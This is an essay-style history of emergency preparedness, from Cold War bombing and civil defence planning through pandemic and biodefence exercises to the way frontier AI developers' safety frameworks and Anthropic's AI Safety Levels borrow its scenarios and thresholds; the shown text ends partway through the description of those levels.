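# Emergency preparedness as a model for governing AI: from critical infrastructure and pandemic planning to frontier AI frameworks

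## What preparedness is and how it differs from insurance, precaution and prevention

Emergency preparedness is planning for a harmful event whose probability nobody can calculate. Before the event happens, planners imagine it in detail, work out what would fail, and build the ability to respond. Governments developed the practice for war and later applied it to power failures, floods, terrorist attacks and pandemics. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have written similar plans for catastrophes their own products might cause.

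The practice matters most where insurance gives out. An insurer can price a danger when past records show how often it strikes and how much damage it does. Suppose that a certain kind of flood costs £10 billion and has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any year. The average annual loss is the damage multiplied by the chance:

£10 billion × 0.01 = £100 million

An insurer that charges somewhat more than this figure, holds enough capital and covers many unrelated risks can expect to stay in business. A government can use the same figure to judge whether a flood barrier is worth its price.

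Now suppose the danger is new, and informed people put its annual chance anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The average loss then ranges from £10 million to £1 billion a year. An insurer may go bankrupt if it charges near the bottom of that range and may find no customers if it charges near the top. A barrier costing £100 million a year would be well worth the money if the highest estimate is right, but not if the lowest is.

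Averaging over the range does not help much, because the result depends on the weights. Equal weights on 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 give an expected loss of £370 million a year. Weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent give £136 million, and there is no record to show which weights are better. Waiting for evidence is slow. If the true annual chance were 1 in 10, the probability of fifty years without the event would be about 1 in 200, so such a period would nearly rule that figure out. But it would hardly help distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, because fifty years without the event has a 61 per cent chance of occurring at the first rate and a 95 per cent chance at the second.

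The sociologist Andrew Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, associates preparedness with threats that could be catastrophic and whose probability cannot be calculated. New diseases are a standard example. Doctors can estimate the chance of catching tuberculosis in a given population, but, as the anthropologist Frédéric Keck points out, nobody can calculate the chance that a new virus will emerge from a given number of pigs and poultry.

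Insurers do sometimes price a catastrophe that has no adequate record, and they do it by imagining the event first, much as emergency planners do. The geographer Ben Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, describes a pandemic model from Risk Management Solutions, a firm that supplies insurers. The model generates roughly 2,000 possible pandemics, varying how infectious and lethal the virus is, where and when the outbreak starts, and what countermeasures are taken. Analysts estimate losses across the set. Stephen Collier (2008), in *Enacting catastrophe*, calls this kind of knowledge "enactment" and traces it from American civil defence planning in the late 1940s, through the natural hazard models of the 1960s and 1970s, to the assessment of terrorism risk. The resulting price is only as good as the assumptions behind the imagined events. When writers on preparedness call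 a probability incalculable, they are best read as meaning that nobody can derive it from a record of similar events.

### Planning without a probability

The officials of an imaginary city worry about losing electricity for a week in winter, but they do not know how likely this is. They write out the week hour by hour and notice that the water pumps would stop on the first day and the hospital generators would run out of fuel on the third. They sign a contract for emergency fuel and give a named official the authority to decide who gets it. When they rehearse the plan, they discover that the pumps at the fuel depot run on mains electricity. They give the depot its own generator, rewrite the plan and schedule another rehearsal.

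No one needed to know the probability of a blackout at any point in this sequence. It also didn't matter much whether a storm or a cyberattack had caused it, since the hospital needs the same fuel in either case. *Preparedness Indicators* (Lakoff, 2022), a later article on pandemic planning, reduces the method to a "kit" with three parts: a list of actions that the government must take, an imaginative enactment of the event, and a self-assessment based on that enactment.

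The lack of a probability does matter when officials decide how much to spend. A flood insurer knows roughly when the premium is high enough. Emergency planners have no such stopping point, because a rehearsal can always reveal another gap. As Lakoff observes, the answer to whether a country is ready is therefore always no. In an interview with the anthropologist Joanne Nucho, in *Succeeding through Failure*, Lakoff says that when a plan fails, officials seldom ask whether preparedness was the right approach. They call for more exercises, more assessments of vulnerability and better early warning, so preparedness "succeeds even when it fails". This is a serious weakness in a method that governments use to justify spending, though it does not make the fuel contract a bad idea.

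### Prevention, precaution and preemption

Insurance spreads the cost of an event without changing the event itself. Prevention removes a known cause of harm using methods that people have good reason to trust, as when a health service vaccinates children against measles. Both depend on experience of the danger. Anderson distinguishes three other approaches, all meant for dangers where experience is a poor guide.

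Precaution means restraining an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. The idea entered European environmental law in the 1970s, and Anderson counts more than 14 definitions of the "precautionary principle" that came out of it. In all of them, precaution begins once somebody has identified a particular threat, even if scientists still disagree about it, and has to take effect before the damage becomes irreversible. Examples include moratoriums on new technologies and cuts in carbon emissions. The difficulty is deciding how much people should give up now to avoid a harm that may never come.

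Preemption starts earlier, before the threat has taken a definite form. Anderson's main example is the 2002 US National Security Strategy, which announced action against threats that had not yet fully formed, and the Iraq war that followed. Those who act preemptively set off new events and must deal with the side effects, which in Anderson's account include the new security threats that the war produced.

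Precaution and preemption are meant to stop an event from happening. Preparedness, in Anderson's scheme, is meant to keep the event's effects from spreading through the systems people rely on. Anderson's example is British planning under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which Parliament passed after a fuel crisis and an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease among farm animals disrupted the country. British cities set up rest centres and evacuation points, and firms installed back-up communications in anonymous industrial units.

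The differences are easiest to see when all five approaches address the same danger, here pandemic influenza.

| Approach | What people need to know | What they do about pandemic influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | How often the event occurs and what it costs | Buy cover for lost trade |
| Prevention | What causes the harm and what removes the cause | Vaccinate poultry against a known strain |
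| Precaution | That a particular activity may do irreversible harm | Suspend risky experiments on flu viruses |
| Preemption | That a threat could form, though it has not yet | Create new strains in a laboratory to learn how to counter them |
| Preparedness | What would fail if the event happened | Stockpile antiviral drugs and rehearse their distribution |

Precaution and preemption can be opposites, since a preemptive programme may exist to carry out the very experiments that a cautious regulator would suspend. Preparedness is compatible with either, and also with doing nothing about the source of the danger. A government can rehearse for a reactor accident while it licenses new reactors. This flexibility makes preparedness easier to agree on than precaution, but it also gives critics a reason to be suspicious of it.

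In practice, governments combine these approaches. Anderson stresses that the response to one danger can include several of them, and British contingency planning includes some prevention. *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared* (Lakoff 2008) describes how, over three decades, American health officials who had treated infectious disease as a problem of prevention came to treat it as a problem of preparedness as well.

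### Three forms of security

Collier and Lakoff explain this change by distinguishing three forms of security according to what governments have tried to protect. Sovereign state security protects a state's territory and rule from enemies, mainly with armies, borders and police. Population security protects the health and welfare of the population. It addresses dangers that occur regularly, such as endemic disease, industrial accidents and poverty in old age, so officials can count them and respond with sanitation, vaccination or social insurance.

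Vital systems security protects the systems on which collective life depends. Collier and Lakoff (2015), in *Vital Systems Security*, date its beginnings to the early 20th century, when planners noticed how much people depended on interlinked transport, electricity and water. Cold War planners developed its techniques for nuclear war, and other officials later applied them to natural disasters and pandemics. These dangers are rare and sudden, so statistics on past harm are a poor guide. *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018), an article on Lakoff's work, contrasts public health officials, who often set priorities by the burden of disease, with preparedness planners, who look at what an outbreak would do to vital systems.

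Lakoff told Nucho, for example, that "flattening the curve" during Covid-19 aimed to spread infections over time so that hospitals could keep working, which was a separate goal from reducing the total number of infections. The category of "essential worker" similarly came from lists of the sectors that a country must keep running. Both ideas make sense as ways to protect a system, whereas a government concerned only with population security might have started with the people most likely to die.

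Protecting systems also has a political advantage. An essay on Hurricane Katrina from the US Social Science Research Council (SSRC) contrasts preparedness, which has wide support as a task for the state, with the other problems the storm raised, including racial inequality and concentrated urban poverty. Lakoff, however, told Nucho that people who work within preparedness have trouble asking about causes of failure outside its scope, such as inequality or public distrust of experts.

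Collier and Lakoff also argue that vital systems security needs no extraordinary executive powers. Officials assess vulnerabilities, assign responsibilities and close gaps in advance, as a routine part of constitutional government. They are responding to much of the academic writing on emergencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which followed the German jurist Carl Schmitt and the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben. In this tradition an emergency is the moment when a ruler suspends the law, and Agamben argued that such suspension had become a normal way of governing.

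The evidence for this is mainly American. *The government of emergency* (Collier and Lakoff, 2021) follows experts in obscure federal offices through the Great Depression, the Second World War and the Cold War. Reformers of the 1920s and 1930s wanted a president who could act quickly in a crisis without becoming a despot, and they built the means of handling emergencies into normal administration. The result, as Lakoff described it to Nucho, was a small coordinating office with little operational capacity of its own. It works if its leaders are competent and it keeps good relations with other agencies. It also depends on public trust in government experts, which the reformers took for granted.

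Their argument refutes the general claim that emergency government must mean suspending the law, but it does not show that governments will refrain from suspending it. Adey, Anderson and Graham's *Governing Emergencies* takes the more careful position that the "state of exception" is one of several ways of governing emergencies and may exist alongside the others. Lawful measures can also be drastic, as the closures of schools and businesses in 2020 were even where legislatures had authorised them.

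### Scenarios, thresholds and response plans

Preparedness planners use scenarios, which are detailed accounts of possible events, to test plans rather than to make predictions. Anderson describes a British government study of infrastructure and climate change that includes four scenarios and a warning not to treat any of them as a forecast. One of them, "Tribal Trading", depicts empty cities and clustered rural communities after a run of extreme weather. In an exercise, people act out a scenario. In Dark Winter, an exercise held in the United States in June 2001, twelve former senior officials played the National Security Council during an imaginary smallpox attack on three shopping malls.

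A threshold is a warning level that planners fix in advance and tie to an action. Lakoff's *Unprepared* (2017) describes the alert systems and "trigger devices" that now connect health authorities, government officials and vaccine manufacturers. Fixing the level early spares officials an argument during a crisis, but they still have to decide how high to set it. A low threshold causes false alarms, which waste money and reduce trust, while a high one may trigger the alarm too late to help.

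A response plan sets out who does what. The 1957 American plan for surviving a nuclear attack, which Lakoff examines, contained dozens of pages of tables listing each step, its timing and the agency responsible. The Agriculture Department, for instance, had to develop a food rationing system. Such a list is of little use unless each agency has the authority, staff and equipment to carry out its steps, and planners test this with exercises.

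OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each of the three has a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards; OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks describe capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and set out the stronger safeguards that the company should have in place when a model reaches one. The imagined catastrophes and the thresholds come directly from emergency planning. However, a promise to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready is precaution in Anderson's sense, and a company can make that promise without planning what anyone would do if the catastrophe happened. Whether the preparedness style suits AI is in dispute. Much depends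 on whether crossing a threshold actually leads companies or governments to act, and on whether their scenarios and scores make them better prepared for the emergency that actually occurs.

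## How planning for air war became planning for pandemics

Many emergency planning techniques come from studies of how to bomb a country. In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers, wanted to know how a limited number of bombers could defeat an industrial power. They argued that the parts of a modern economy depend on one another so closely that the loss of a few would stop the rest, an idea that became known as the industrial web theory. The instructors never set out the theory in a single document, so West (1999), in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, pieces it together from lecture notes and course texts.

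Muir Fairchild, who taught bombardment at the school, made the case in a series of lectures in 1939. He recalled that merely speeding up American production in the First World War had caused shortages of food and fuel, congested transport, labour unrest and low morale. Bombers, he argued, could cause far worse disruption by hitting a small number of essential plants. According to *Vital and Vulnerable*, he also rejected the direct bombing of civilians as unethical, diplomatically damaging and less effective. He wanted economists, statisticians and technical experts to choose the targets in peacetime.

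The instructors knew little about foreign factories, so they practised on their own country. One of Fairchild's lectures covered the industrial area around New York. Another favourite example was a 1936 flood in Pittsburgh that held up much of American aircraft production by closing a plant that made a special propeller spring. In August 1941 several former instructors, by then on the Army's air staff, wrote the theory into the plan for an air war against Germany, with electric power, transport and oil as the main targets.

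Planners still needed a way to choose between targets such as oil refineries and steelworks. Economists in the wartime intelligence units found one by tracing the flow of materials through the enemy's economy. According to Limn's *The Bombing Encyclopedia of the World*, they judged each industry by its "cushion" (available reserves), its "depth" (how long damage would take to affect military supplies) and its "substitutability" (how easily something else could replace the product).

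Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of ball bearings a day and has 3,000 tonnes in stock. The stock lasts 30 days if bombing stops all production, and 60 days if it stops only half. If engineers can also redesign machines to use a fifth fewer bearings, the daily shortfall drops to 30 tonnes and the stock lasts 100 days, which may be long enough to rebuild the factories. Something similar happened in 1943, when American bombers twice attacked the bearing factories at Schweinfurt. The Germans drew on their stocks, moved machinery elsewhere and changed their designs, and arms production continued.

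After the war, the US Air Force wanted to know how German industry had survived so much bombing. Analysts concluded, as Lakoff told Nucho, that the economy had been resilient because it had spare capacity and could replace critical inputs. A government could use the same analysis for defence by stockpiling supplies and finding substitutes before an attack.

### Turning the analysis on the United States

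The US War Department created the Strategic Bombing Survey to measure what the bombing campaigns had achieved. Its investigators examined the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and asked what would have happened to an American city. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946) reports that a few hundred people in tunnel shelters at Nagasaki survived, some of them almost directly under the explosion. The investigators recommended building shelters, planning evacuations, and dispersing factories and hospitals. They also recommended organising the American economy and administration so that no small group of attacks could paralyse them.

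The Survey presented these conclusions separately from its measurements because the conclusions had "a different sort of validity". It also conceded that the surest way to avoid destruction was to avoid war, and that protective measures would do little against a full and sustained attack, a limit that later planners found harder to keep in mind.

Meanwhile, the Air Force was compiling a list of potential bombing targets worldwide. James Lowe, who directed research for its Strategic Vulnerability Branch, called the list the Bombing Encyclopedia. Clerks punched the details of each factory, power station or railway yard onto a card, and a machine could pick out all the fighter aircraft plants near Moscow, or near New York. Lowe said that a country might offer 70,000 possible targets, of which an air force could reach perhaps 70, or 7, so the analyst had to find the ones whose loss would do the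 most damage.

Limn contrasts this catalogue with a statistical record of past events. Lowe's analysts listed what existed and what depended on it, then worked out what would happen if part of it disappeared.

In the 1950s several of these analysts moved to the Office of Defense Mobilization, the White House agency that planned how the economy would function in a war, and applied the method to the United States. The office stored data on computer tape, including the location and output of about 20,000 factories, the 400 largest power stations, and the population of 25,000 places. Its staff then simulated nuclear attacks and estimated the damage.

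Arthur Flemming, the head of the office, told Congress in 1956 that these estimates left out something important. The computers could show which factories a given attack would destroy, but not how much the country could still produce, because every finished product depended on a chain of suppliers. At the same hearings Walmer Strope, an analyst at a naval laboratory, described a dry dock that could withstand a blast of 50 pounds per square inch. The dock relied on a power plant that could withstand only 5. Since it needed both structures to work, its real level of protection was that of the weaker one:

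min(50, 5) = 5 pounds per square inch

Spending more on the dock would achieve nothing, whereas strengthening the power plant to 10 would double the protection of the whole. Strope thought planners could apply this "weak-link" analysis to a city and eventually to the nation. Collier and Lakoff describe how others adopted the approach in *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival*. In 1960 the Stanford Research Institute studied how losing individual pumps and pipes would affect the national oil pipeline network. Another contractor built a computer model of thousands of linked economic activities.

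The agency changed its name twice, and by 1962 it was the Office of Emergency Planning. Its director, Edward McDermott, said it was responsible for food, fuel, transport, telecommunications and constitutional government. Officials could use the analysis to decide rationally which links to strengthen first, but not to determine whether any amount of strengthening would be enough to survive a war with hydrogen bombs. The Bombing Survey had already given them reasons to doubt that it would.

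### Kahn's scenarios and the civil defence exercises

Nobody had fought a nuclear war, and many people refused to think about one in detail. Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, considered this refusal dangerous. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) included a table of possible outcomes, from 2 million American dead and a one-year economic recovery to 160 million dead and a recovery lasting a century. He argued that these outcomes differed enough to justify preparations that would move the country from a worse one to a better one.

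Kahn had no experience of such wars to draw on, so he explored them through scenarios, a word borrowed from the film industry. A scenario began with a plausible crisis and followed it step by step, which made readers notice where someone would have to make a decision and what that person would know at the time. Critics found the exercise obscene, and the mathematician James Newman, reviewing the book in *Scientific American*, treated it as a tract on mass murder.

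There is also a logical difficulty. Detail makes a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the chance of the whole sequence is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Kahn did not offer scenarios as forecasts, but officials who spend two days working through one may forget this. The term "scenario" later spread to business and public policy, and its meaning became so unsettled that Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, combined existing definitions instead of proposing another.

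Civil defence officials were simulating attacks before Kahn's book appeared. From 1954 to 1961 the federal government ran a yearly exercise called Operation Alert, in which sirens sounded, people in many cities took cover and officials calculated the casualties. In 1955 President Eisenhower and thousands of federal employees left Washington for emergency sites outside the city. Planners had spent years designing an emergency government that would stay within ordinary law, but on the first day Eisenhower set their plan aside and unexpectedly declared simulated martial law across the whole country. The exercise was a useful test of the plan, and its result counts against the more confident versions of Collier and Lakoff's argument that this kind of planning makes emergency powers unnecessary.

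### One plan for every hazard

Local civil defence directors, whose salaries were partly federally funded, had sirens, radios and shelters for a nuclear war that never came. Floods, hurricanes and tornadoes struck every year, so the directors wanted to use these resources for natural disasters too, and the federal government gradually allowed it. The mathematician Robert Kupperman, who worked at the emergency office in the late 1960s and early 1970s, looked for problems that very different crises share, such as poor information and confusion over who is in charge.

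This led to all-hazards planning, in which a government writes one plan around the tasks that most disasters require: warning people, moving them, sheltering and feeding them, treating the injured and restoring power. Short annexes cover what is specific to a chemical spill or an earthquake. Collier and Lakoff's *The Vulnerability of Vital Systems* treats all-hazards planning as a separate step in the history, after wartime targeting and Cold War mobilization.

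By the 1970s, responsibility for disasters was scattered across so many federal agencies that state governors complained they did not know whom to call. In 1979 President Carter merged several of these agencies into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which made all-hazards planning its official approach. This saves money and gives planners regular practice, since a town that evacuates for floods learns something about evacuating for other hazards. But someone still has to decide which hazards the common plan should fit best. In the 1980s FEMA devoted much of its effort to preparing to keep the government running after a nuclear attack, and in 1992 its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in Florida caused a scandal.

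### Two influenza scares

Public health officials had long judged a vaccine by weighing the risk of an outbreak against the risk of side effects. Collier and Lakoff argue in *The Problem of Securing Health* that in 1976 American officials had no agreed way to do this when they didn't know how likely an outbreak was.

In February 1976 a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and tests showed that several recruits had caught a swine influenza virus. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, but nobody could say how likely it was to spread. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had observed that pandemics came about every 11 years, according to two insiders' reflections in the National Academies' *The Domestic and International Impacts of the 2009-H1N1 Influenza A Pandemic* (2010). The pattern fitted 1946, 1957 and 1968, but three dates are weak evidence for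 a forecast, and after 1968 no new strain caused a pandemic until 2009.

President Ford announced in March that the government would try to vaccinate the entire population, more than 200 million people, before winter. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers for a vaccine with no claims history, so Congress had to transfer the liability to the government. Vaccination began in October. By December about 40 million people had received the vaccine and no epidemic had appeared. But doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing and sometimes fatal condition, among those vaccinated, and the government stopped the programme.

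Counting deaths alone, the officials' decision to vaccinate was reasonable. Suppose a pandemic like that of 1968 would kill 50 in every 100,000 people and vaccination would save 35 of them. Later studies put the additional cases of Guillain-Barré at about 1 in every 100,000 people vaccinated. If 5 per cent of those patients died, the vaccine would cause 0.05 deaths per 100,000. Vaccination would then be expected to save more lives than it took if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.05 ÷ 35, or about 1 in 700, and few experts in early 1976 would have put the chance lower than that.

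The better criticism, made by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), is that officials combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. The country could have stored the vaccine until the virus appeared somewhere else. Russell Alexander, a government adviser, sought a threshold when he asked what evidence would change the committee's mind about vaccinating everyone at once, but he got no answer.

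The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended waiting, which looks wise in hindsight. *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the “Lessons” of 1976* (2010) attributes the recommendation largely to practical limits. Most member states could not make enough inactivated vaccine, and experts at the WHO meeting worried about using live-virus vaccines prematurely. Waiting also relied on an uneven international surveillance system to detect the virus in time.

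Lakoff's article on the "generic biothreat" compares this episode with 2005, when the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about half of the people in Asia known to have caught it but was not spreading readily between people. On 1 November President Bush announced a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. No one proposed vaccinating the population. The money would have bought H5N1 vaccine for 20 million people, stocks of antiviral drugs, new vaccine factories and disease surveillance abroad, and given states $100 million to finish and rehearse their plans. The federal government advised businesses and public services to plan how to operate with up to 40 per cent of their staff absent.

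Lakoff sees the difference in what officials were trying to protect. In 1976 they wanted to make each American immune to a particular virus, and the effort was wasted if that virus failed to spread. In 2005 they wanted hospitals, factories and government offices to be ready for a virus that did not yet exist in its dangerous form. Most of what they bought would keep some of its value whatever happened, and a single winter without a pandemic could not show that preparing had been a mistake.

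About $5 billion of the $7.1 billion was for vaccines and antiviral drugs, the traditional tools of prevention, so the contrast can be overstated. But officials now treated these as capacity to hold in reserve, in effect accepting the separation that Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended. Congress continued in this direction with the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which gave health departments new duties for emergencies of every kind.

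### Dark Winter

Between the two influenza scares, exercises did much to convince many American officials that a biological attack was a real possibility. The best known is Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise that a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University held with three partner institutes on 22 and 23 June 2001. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. James Woolsey, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, played the agency's director, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists questioned the players at mock press conferences.

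The players held three meetings of the National Security Council, covering two weeks of an epidemic set in December 2002. At the first, they learned that smallpox had appeared in Oklahoma City, with suspected cases in Georgia and Pennsylvania. They had 12 million doses of vaccine for a population of about 280 million and had to choose who should get them. They also had to decide whether to close state borders, and found that governors and federal officials disagreed about who had the power to do it. Hospitals filled with patients and with frightened people who were not ill. By the last meeting there were 16,000 cases in 25 states, 1,000 people had died, and the vaccine was running out.

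Lakoff identifies two functions of such an exercise. According to the abstract of Lakoff's article, it creates a sense of urgency without the event itself, and it produces knowledge about weaknesses in the response. Dark Winter did both. The shortage of vaccine was real, and so was the legal uncertainty. But much of the urgency came from the organisers' assumptions about how fast the disease would spread. They began with 3,000 infections and had each case infect ten others, which gave the following projection if nobody managed to contain the outbreak:

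3,000 → 30,000 → 300,000 → 3,000,000

Later in 2001 the British modellers Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated from historical outbreaks that each case would infect between 3.5 and 6 people in a population with little immunity. At a rate of 4, the fourth figure in the sequence is 192,000, which would still be a disaster but is about one-sixteenth of the number given to the players. Lakoff, as quoted on the journal's companion page, says the exercise served "to authorize knowledge claims in the absence of actual events". It gave good support to the claim that the country lacked vaccine, but much less to the claim that a million Americans might die.

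Terrorists attacked New York and Washington less than three months after the Dark Winter exercise, and letters containing anthrax followed. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $294.8 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005, and the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. No one can say how much of this was due to the exercise, since the attacks would have raised spending anyway. Dark Winter probably had more influence on the choice of smallpox, which the attackers had not used.

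In December 2002 the government announced a plan to vaccinate health workers and then up to 10 million "first responders" (police officers, firefighters and medical staff). Collier and Lakoff describe how the plan failed. The government's expert advisory committee had to weigh the vaccine's known and occasionally fatal side effects against an attack of unknown probability, and could not produce a convincing recommendation. Nurses and doctors doubted that an attack was likely and did not want to take a medical risk for national security. Fewer than 40,000 civilians were vaccinated.

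A second dispute concerned computer systems that searched drug sales and other data for early signs of an outbreak. National security officials wanted the systems to be highly sensitive, because any anomaly might be the start of an attack. But local health officials had to investigate the alarms, nearly all of them false, with staff they needed for existing cases of disease. One of the early developers complained that the systems nominally covered 80 per cent of the country but were useless in practice, because local departments lacked the people to follow up a warning.

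### From 15 scenarios to a list of capabilities

An exercise like Dark Winter reveals weaknesses in the response to one imaginary event. After 2001 the federal government wanted a general standard of readiness for every city and state. In December 2003 President Bush ordered the new Department of Homeland Security to set a national preparedness goal. Officials used a Pentagon method called capabilities-based planning. Military planners had adopted it after the Cold War because they no longer knew which enemy they would fight, so they specified what their forces should be able to do.

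1. White House staff and the department wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, each with an estimate of deaths, damage and disruption. One was a 10-kiloton nuclear explosion in a city, and another was an aerosol attack with anthrax.
2. Planners went through the scenarios and listed everything that somebody would have to do to prevent each event, limit the damage, respond and recover. The resulting Universal Task List had about 1,600 tasks.
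3. They picked out roughly 300 critical tasks, those that a major event would require and that a failure in would cost lives.
4. They grouped these into the Target Capabilities List, which had 36 entries in 2005 and 37 in the 2007 edition. Each capability combined plans, people, equipment, training and exercises.
5. They attached measures to each capability, so that states and cities could compare what they had with what they needed, apply for federal grants to fill the gaps and test the result in another exercise.

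The anthrax scenario shows how an imaginary attack became a requirement. People who have inhaled anthrax spores need antibiotics before they fall ill, so federal planners wanted cities to be able to supply their whole population within 48 hours of a decision to do so. Suppose a city has a million people and the drugs take 12 hours to arrive from the national stockpile. That leaves 36 hours, and with 50 distribution points open day and night, each must serve:

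1,000,000 ÷ (36 × 50) ≈ 556 people an hour

The mayor now knows how many nurses and volunteers to recruit and how many school gymnasiums to reserve. But the calculation depends entirely on the scenario, and a different scenario would have required different resources.

This is why the choice of the 15 scenarios mattered. Twelve were deliberate attacks using nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, conventional explosives or computers. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Planning for the most demanding scenarios largely prepares a country to respond to and recover from lesser events too, since hospitals need spare beds after a bomb or an earthquake. But preventing a terrorist attack takes intelligence and police work that don't help against a hurricane, and money spent on detectors and protective suits can't be spent on levees. The Government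 Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated in 2005 that almost three of every four dollars in the main federal grants for first responders went to programmes with an explicit terrorism focus.

The list was therefore all-hazards in form, but recent attacks had determined much of its content. Because the planners' method did not use probabilities, nobody could show that 12 out of 15 was the wrong proportion. The pandemic scenario was also fairly mild, with 87,000 American deaths, compared with more than a million from Covid-19. In 2011, FEMA replaced the list with a shorter set of "core capabilities" and asked states to assess their own threats.

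### Preparedness between states

A country can stockpile drugs and rehearse their distribution, but it depends on other countries to report a new disease. Until 2005 the international rules required governments to notify WHO only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. The rules did not cover new diseases, and this gap became clear in 2003, when the Chinese authorities concealed the early spread of SARS, a new and deadly respiratory infection.

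WHO's member states adopted the revised International Health Regulations in May 2005, and the regulations came into force two years later. They replace the list of three diseases with a test for events of any kind. A government must assess whether an event seriously affects public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread abroad, or might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A cluster of severe pneumonia would qualify even if laboratory tests found no cause. Governments must always report four diseases, including smallpox and any new subtype of human influenza.

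WHO may also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask the government concerned to verify them. After consulting a committee of experts, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and recommend measures to other countries. The first such declaration was for influenza in 2009. Lakoff's *A Dearth of Numbers* contrasts the actuary, who calculates from past data, with the sentinel, who watches for new threats. The regulations set up a network of sentinels and a threshold for acting on what they report.

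The other half of the regulations resembles the American capabilities list. Every state must be able to detect, investigate, report and respond to unusual disease, from local clinics to the national government, and must maintain certain services at ports and airports. WHO's 2007 annual report presented all this as "public health security", arguing that stopping disease at the border was no longer enough and that countries had to prepare for unknown outbreaks in advance.

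The bargain is less attractive to a poor country than it sounds. The country pays for surveillance that may mainly protect others, and honestly reporting an outbreak can drive away tourists and reduce exports. The American biologist Joshua Lederberg, an early advocate of global disease surveillance, openly called the proposal "selfishly motivated". Collier and Lakoff point out that emergency measures of this kind appeal to donors because they seem to work anywhere, whatever the state of the local clinics, but often they do not. When Egypt followed WHO guidance and ordered a mass cull of poultry in Cairo to stop bird flu, families who lived off their chickens hid them because they distrusted the promise of compensation.

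The regulations contain no penalty for a government that fails to build the required capacities, and they came with no dedicated fund to pay for them. States had until June 2012 to comply, and at the deadline more than a hundred asked for another two years.

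## How AI developers' safety frameworks took up the style

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. The company promised to pause training or delay releasing a model whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

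AI developers' safety frameworks look a lot like the plans that governments wrote for nuclear attack and pandemics. The companies may have copied emergency planners, picked up some common vocabulary, or found that anyone who plans for an unprecedented disaster ends up with scenarios and warning levels. The best evidence of copying is an author's acknowledgement of a source, followed by people who worked in both fields, then shared vocabulary, and finally shared structure. The clearest acknowledgement in the founding documents is Anthropic's, which concerns the rules for handling dangerous organisms in laboratories.

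### The biosafety levels

Since 1984 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health have published a manual for laboratories that work with infectious organisms. According to the current edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, more than 200 specialists contributed to it, and it is meant as advice, not regulation. The manual describes four biosafety levels, and ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety, sets out what each level adds to the one below in its *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021).

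Biosafety level 1 is for well-understood organisms that do not regularly make healthy adults ill, such as the harmless strains of *E. coli* used in teaching. Staff wear gloves, wash their hands, keep food out of the room and disinfect their benches.

Level 2 is for organisms that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk, such as salmonella. The laboratory limits who can enter and runs an occupational health programme. Staff use a biosafety cabinet, an enclosed workbench with filtered air, for any procedure that might cause a splash or a fine spray.

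Level 3 is for organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Staff enter through two self-closing doors in a row and do all work with live organisms in a biosafety cabinet. Air flows in from the corridor, so a leaked organism does not drift out.

Level 4 is for organisms that often kill, can spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment. Florida State University's *BSL-4* gives the Marburg virus as an example. Staff change their clothes, pass through airlocks, work in full-body suits with their own air supply and shower on the way out. The walls, floor and ceiling form a sealed shell, and staff decontaminate all waste before it leaves.

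A biosafety level describes a room and the procedures in it, while a risk group classifies organisms. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* explains that the two correlate but are not the same. A risk assessment connects them, because the danger also depends on what people are doing. For the bacterium that causes melioidosis, a tropical disease, the manual recommends level 3 for most work with contaminated samples but accepts level 2 for starting a culture from a patient's sample.

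### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic wrote that its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were "modeled loosely after" the biosafety levels. Like the biosafety levels, the ASLs are cumulative, and each pairs a degree of danger with a set of measures.

ASL-1 covers systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 or a program that only plays chess. They need no special measures.

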